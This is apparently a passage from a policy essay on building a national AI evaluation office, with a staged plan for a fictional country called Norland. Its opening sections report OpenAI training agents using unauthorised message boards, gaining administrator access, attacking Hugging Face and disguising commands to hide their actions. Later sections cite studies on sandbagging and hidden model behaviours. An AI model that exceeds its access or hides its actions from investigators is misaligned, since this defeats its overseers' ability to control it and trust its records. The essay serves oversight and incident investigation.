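There were also earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. Each incident on its own could easily look like an odd fault in a single training run, but a body that collected reports of such incidents might have recognised the pattern while it was still harmless.

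The investigation shows how hard it will be to learn from incidents like this. OpenAI first provided about 285 records of agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. They revised their report substantially as a result. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have understood much less.

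They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR wants investigations to cover both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators could publish the basic facts first, after a quick, narrow investigation. That order seems sensible if the full investigation follows, because explaining what happened doesn't prevent the next incident unless somebody also checks the fixes.

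The records weren't completely reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had disguised at least one command as another. These were small experiments that the investigators could easily spot. METR saw no sign that agents had erased evidence of their actions on a larger scale, but it couldn't rule this out. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice.

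A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought OpenAI's terms were too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested a law that would apply above a set severity. The comparison is good because the board doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate and doesn't regulate airlines. METR was grateful that OpenAI cooperated, but other developers may be less willing to.

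At the July hearing in Congress, Obernolte said the attack showed the urgency of CAISI's work, according to FedScoop, but two months later his bill still hadn't reached the House floor. A permanent investigation team would depend less on congressional attention, since it could collect evidence while politicians were deciding what to do.

Such a team would need the evidence to be intact when it arrived. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board and could probably have altered the messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did. A law could require developers to copy their records to a separate system as soon as they suspect an incident, which would cost little compared with the investigation.

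## Drawing up a staged plan and testing whether the body works

A legal duty to copy records costs little, but it helps only if parliament passes it before an incident. Test questions, however early somebody writes them, will need rewriting within months. A founder can therefore use the upfront strategy for some parts of the body and the small-steps strategy for the rest.

### What to obtain first

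The first budget should cover anything that takes longer to obtain than the warning the body can expect, and anything staff would need on the day of the first serious incident. Legal powers, security clearances and secure space take a long time to obtain. A phone line for reporting incidents takes only a week to set up, but every developer must know the number before something goes wrong. Test design, thresholds and report formats can wait, because the body can change them quickly and will choose better ones after some practice.

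Watney compares preparing for rapid AI progress to buying a fire extinguisher, which people do without expecting a fire. The comparison suits a reserve of outside experts better than it suits a secure centre, because paying 40 vetted experts $1,500 a day for five days of exercises would cost only $300,000 a year.

Early purchases should also be useful in many kinds of emergency. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue for planning around what a government must be able to do, whatever the emergency. They rated 13 such capabilities against a range of AI crises and judged that a government could improvise only one of them in time. In some scenarios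 where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of those could make the whole response fail.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the team did the ratings itself and had time for just 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list. But one of its suggestions, deciding now which agency will lead in each kind of crisis, would take almost no resources.

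### A three-stage plan

Suppose a country called Norland sets up an AI Evaluation Office. One law contains the powers for all three stages, so the Office doesn't have to win a new political fight each time it grows. The powers for each later stage take effect only when Norland's audit office certifies that the condition for that stage holds. Staff numbers follow the earlier worked example, in which every three employees complete about one evaluation a year.

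| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24, plus 40 experts in reserve | 48, plus the reserve | 96, plus the reserve |
| Yearly staff cost | $9.6 million | $19.2 million | $38.4 million |
| Powers | Receive compulsory incident reports, order developers to preserve records, demand documents, publish findings, and ask a regulator for a two-week emergency hold on a release | Also test any frontier model before release, including a version without safeguards | Also impose a two-week hold itself when a result crosses a set threshold |
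| Secure space | Borrowed, while engineers design a permanent site | Borrowed, while builders work on the site | Its own site |
| Yearly outputs | 8 evaluations with public summaries, and an emergency exercise | 16 evaluations, an exercise, and retests of serious faults | 32 evaluations, an exercise, retests, and a rehearsal of the hold |
| Signs of need for the next stage (any one) | A model takes over a simulated network with active defenders in 5 of 20 runs; AI agents break into a Norland organisation; or a quarter of requested evaluations start over 30 days late for six months | A model does the same without setting off an alarm; an AI incident kills someone or costs over $100 million; or the same backlog returns | None. Further growth needs a new law, and the Office shrinks if a third of its capacity stands idle for two years |

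The three signs of need have different weaknesses. A capability result gives the earliest warning but depends on the quality of the Office's tests. An incident is harder to deny but comes late. A backlog shows that the staff are overworked but not that anyone is in danger.

Before it expands, the Office also has to show that it is competent by finding enough of the faults that outsiders plant in its work. If a sign of need appears but the Office fails this test, it spends the next six months repairing its methods with help from the reserve. Doubling a team that misses most faults would mainly produce more clean reports that mean little.

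Norland has to check that its conditions for expanding haven't already been met. A model took over AISI's undefended network in spring 2026, so an office that opened that autumn with this result as its condition would have had to expand immediately.

The capability condition also has to allow for the time it takes to hire. Suppose the Office will need its stage 2 staff when models can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, hiring takes 12 months, and the length of task doubles every four months. Hiring should then start when models reach:

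160 ÷ 2^(12 ÷ 4) = 20 hours

If the doubling time turned out to be eight months, the new staff would be ready a year early, at a cost of $9.6 million. If it fell to three months, they would be ready three months late. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that a government project to build advanced AI set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

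### Why agree the conditions in advance

Norland's plan applies the idea of "if-then commitments" to the size and powers of a public body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these commitments a key part of developers' safety policies.

A staged plan makes it harder to delay funding. CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 was the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, would have supported the $100 million amendment that Obernolte withdrew for lack of a firm estimate. With agreed conditions for releasing the money, Congress could have approved the larger sum without knowing when CAISI would need it. Opponents, who can now prevent an increase by doing nothing, would then have had to block the money publicly.

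Agreeing on conditions in advance also helps prevent panicked decisions. Watney warns that if nobody has prepared good ideas before a crisis, politicians may pass symbolic laws or rules that industry has written. After an attack in Norland, the government would release money for 24 more people and activate powers that its lawyers had already drafted. Parliament could still do more, but it would start from a reasonable plan. Politicians may also find it easier to agree on fair conditions before they know which company will cause the incident.

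### How people could game or ignore them

A developer that knows the exact threshold can try to stay just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points out that bank regulators saw this behaviour around fixed limits. It proposes a moving trigger, which would tighten when frontier models' capabilities rise quickly and relax when progress slows. Such a trigger would be harder for developers to time their releases around, but also harder for politicians to understand, and whoever calculated it would face constant lobbying. Norland's mixture of conditions is simpler, and no single developer controls all of them.

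The Office could also cheat by stretching its evaluations. If each took 80 person-weeks instead of 60, its 24 staff would finish six a year instead of eight, and the backlog would seem to justify expansion. The audit office should therefore check a sample of timesheets before it certifies a backlog.

Ministers might argue that agents had only "accessed" a hospital's computers and hadn't broken into them. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over whether someone has crossed a threshold can block action. Norland's law therefore gives the audit office 30 days to decide, after which the finance ministry must release the money unless parliament votes against it.

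A parliament can always change its own law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that AI companies revise their voluntary commitments on their own and that competition weakens those commitments. A government that fears losing AI investment to its neighbours could revise its law for the same reason. A public certificate and a recorded vote would at least let voters see who had abandoned the plan.

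### Published proposals for staged investment

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together in stages. They would start with a pilot and, if it succeeded, buy a larger set of chips and train a larger model, making a new decision every one to two years. The plan follows the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which decided on each new particle accelerator separately. The partners would still commit early to buying chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current generation.

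This project would build AI systems, whereas Norland's Office tests them, but the financial reasoning is similar. Partners can gain confidence in one another before they risk much money. But Belfield doesn't specify what would count as success or who would judge it, and partners who had spent billions on a pilot would have strong reasons to call it successful.

Belfield's plan for domestic regulation also grows in steps. At first, developers would have to notify the government before training a frontier model. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need permission. The requirements would tighten as AI became more capable and the risks rose, but again the plan sets no fixed condition for moving to the next step.

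The Federation of American Scientists' plan for CAISI+ mostly follows a calendar, which is easy to enforce but doesn't adjust for whether the danger has grown or the staff have learned to test well. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method shows what a government should be able to do but not when to invest in it. Norland's plan tries to address both problems, although nobody has tested a plan like it.

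### Rival bodies with the same mission

Watney bases his idea of chartering two or three rival organisations on DARPA, the American defence research agency, which funds competing technical approaches to the same problem. He also asks whether bodies like CAISI could grow faster outside government and join it later if necessary.

DARPA can often tell which approach works by checking whether a machine flies. But two evaluation bodies can disagree about Heron without anyone knowing which is right. Transformer found that vulnerabilities had been credited to AISI and not to CAISI, but even that doesn't show that AISI's approach is better, because AISI has far more money.

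Two full bodies would also be expensive, and developers might cooperate only with the more lenient one. It would be cheaper for Norland to pay a university $4.8 million a year for a rival team of 12 people, which could use its own methods to repeat four of the Office's eight evaluations in stage 1. Developers would have to give both teams the same access. If the rival team did consistently better, the stage 2 money could go to expanding it.

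### Testing the Office with planted faults

A body's founding documents won't show how well it works. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score countries' AI policies from official texts. They state that their scores measure what a policy provides on paper, not how well governments enforce it or what it achieves.

A planted-fault test gives more direct evidence. Every three months, outsiders give Norland's Office 40 packages of material, such as altered models, records of an agent's work and safety reports. Half contain a fault the outsiders planted, and half are clean. At half a person-week per package, a year's tests take 80 person-weeks, or about 8% of the stage 1 staff's time.

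Suppose the Office finds 14 of the 20 faults (70%) in its first test. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the Office might be finding fewer than half of all such faults or the great majority. A pass mark of 14 would also be unfair, because an office that finds 70% of such faults on average would fail about 39% of tests.

Norland therefore combines four tests. If the Office finds 56 of 80 faults, the interval narrows to about 59% to 79%. The pass mark is 49 out of 80, the lowest score whose interval lies entirely above 50%. An office that really finds 70% of faults would pass about 96% of the time, and one that finds half would pass about 3%.

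The clean packages matter as much as the faulty ones. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict outcomes for stroke patients, and mixed them with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times and could see only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, or 96%. But a program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described problems that weren't in the model at all. An office with that record would send developers too many unfounded complaints, so Norland also fails the Office for flagging more than 16 of the 80 clean packages.

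Liu and Yang fixed their scoring rules before the first attempt, and Norland should do the same. They noticed that the three attempts on each model always agreed, so 72 attempts provided no more information than 24. They therefore gave an interval of 80% to 99%, whereas treating all 72 attempts as independent would have given 88% to 99%. A simple script, written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw, found all 24 flaws. The Office could likewise pass by learning which flaws its examiners prefer to plant, so the examiners need to keep inventing new kinds.

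Some faults are much harder to find than others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test by AISI and its partners in which the testers classified one of five models correctly, and two of five after they were allowed to retrain the models. Norland should therefore adjust the mix of faults after a trial run, then keep the difficulty steady so that scores from different years can be compared.

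Planted faults can also show which tools are worth buying. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The investigator identified 35.5% of these behaviours with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. One tool that altered the models' internal workings reduced the score to 22.3%.

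### Other measures of performance

Repeat evaluations test the Office on real models, where nobody knows the right answer. When the university team disagrees with the Office, both teams can examine the raw records together. The two teams may also find more problems together than either would alone. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that combining two human audits raised the average score for identifying faults from 21.9% to 33.9%, assuming somebody could tell which diagnoses were right.

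The Office should also make forecasts, such as an 80% chance that outsiders will break Heron's safeguards within six months. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If eight of ten such forecasts come true, the average is 0.16. If only five do, it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 the Office would get by always forecasting 50%.

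Speed is easier to measure. The Office records the days from request to access, which depend largely on the developer, separately from the days from access to finding, which depend largely on the Office. If it typically takes six weeks to get from access to finding, that would fit within the two months or so between major releases. The Office should also look at the slowest cases, since a developer with something to hide may have caused the delay.

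Finally, the Office measures the share of its findings that lead to action. If it asks for 30 changes in a year and developers make 18, the share is 60%. The Office could raise this figure by asking for trivial changes, so it should report serious findings separately and count a change only after a retest. A low share may also mean that the findings are sound but nobody is required to act on them, as happened to CAISI.

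### Warning signs

One bad figure rarely reveals its own cause, so the table suggests where to look first.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The Office finishes more evaluations but finds fewer planted faults | Rushed work or outdated tests | Reduce the workload and replace the tests |
| A year passes without a serious finding | Capture, weak tests or safer models | Compare planted-fault scores and the rival team's results |
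| Developers accept every finding at once | Findings too minor to cost them anything | Report serious findings separately |
| Public reports stop | Political pressure or fear of helping attackers | Set a legal deadline for summaries, and let dangerous details go to a parliamentary committee |
| The top post stays empty for six months | Low pay or a political dispute | Give a deputy full authority by law |
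| Staff report informally to another office | Ministers want quicker advice | Put the arrangement in writing and publish a summary of the same findings |
| The same two people sign every report | Dependence on a few experts | Train deputies and swap reviewers with another institute |
| Releases double but the budget stays the same | Nobody agreed conditions for growth | Agree them, then ask the audit office to check them yearly |

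According to ABC News, CAISSI showed two of these signs in November 2026, because it had stopped publishing research and was reporting informally to the White House. It also had no permanent head, but the post had been empty for less than six months.

### Who should review it, and when to close it

Norland's audit office can check spending, dates and expansion conditions every year, but it probably can't judge a hacking test. So every three years, a technical panel should read the unredacted reports and choose some evaluations to repeat. The panel could have five members: two from a foreign institute, one from aviation or medical safety, one from a hospital or bank that relies on the findings, and a statistician. Developers should give evidence to the panel but not sit on it. The panel should send its report directly to Parliament, so that the minister responsible for the Office can't edit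 it first.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether each government it compares publishes its AI budget and whether an audit or oversight body has published an inspection of government AI since 2024. These are good minimum requirements, but a published inspection can still miss the main problem.

Reform makes sense when the panel can name the cause of a failure. If the Office scores below 49 out of 80, for example, it could lose the right to expand and have a year to replace its weakest tests. If it fails again, its head of testing should probably leave the post.

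It makes sense to close the Office if it still fails after that, or if the rival team does the same work better. A weak office can do harm by reassuring people. Suppose 10% of models have a serious fault, and the Office finds 30% of those faults and never raises a false alarm. A model with a clean report still has about a 7% chance of a serious fault, but a hospital may treat it as safe. If the Office found 70% of the faults, the chance would fall to about 3%.

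Before closing the Office, the government has to transfer its incident line, secret tests and records of near misses to another body. The old and new teams should run the incident line together for a few months, since developers may keep calling the old number. If the three-yearly review doesn't happen on time, the Office should continue at its present size. Otherwise, a minister who disliked the Office's findings could close it by never appointing the review panel.
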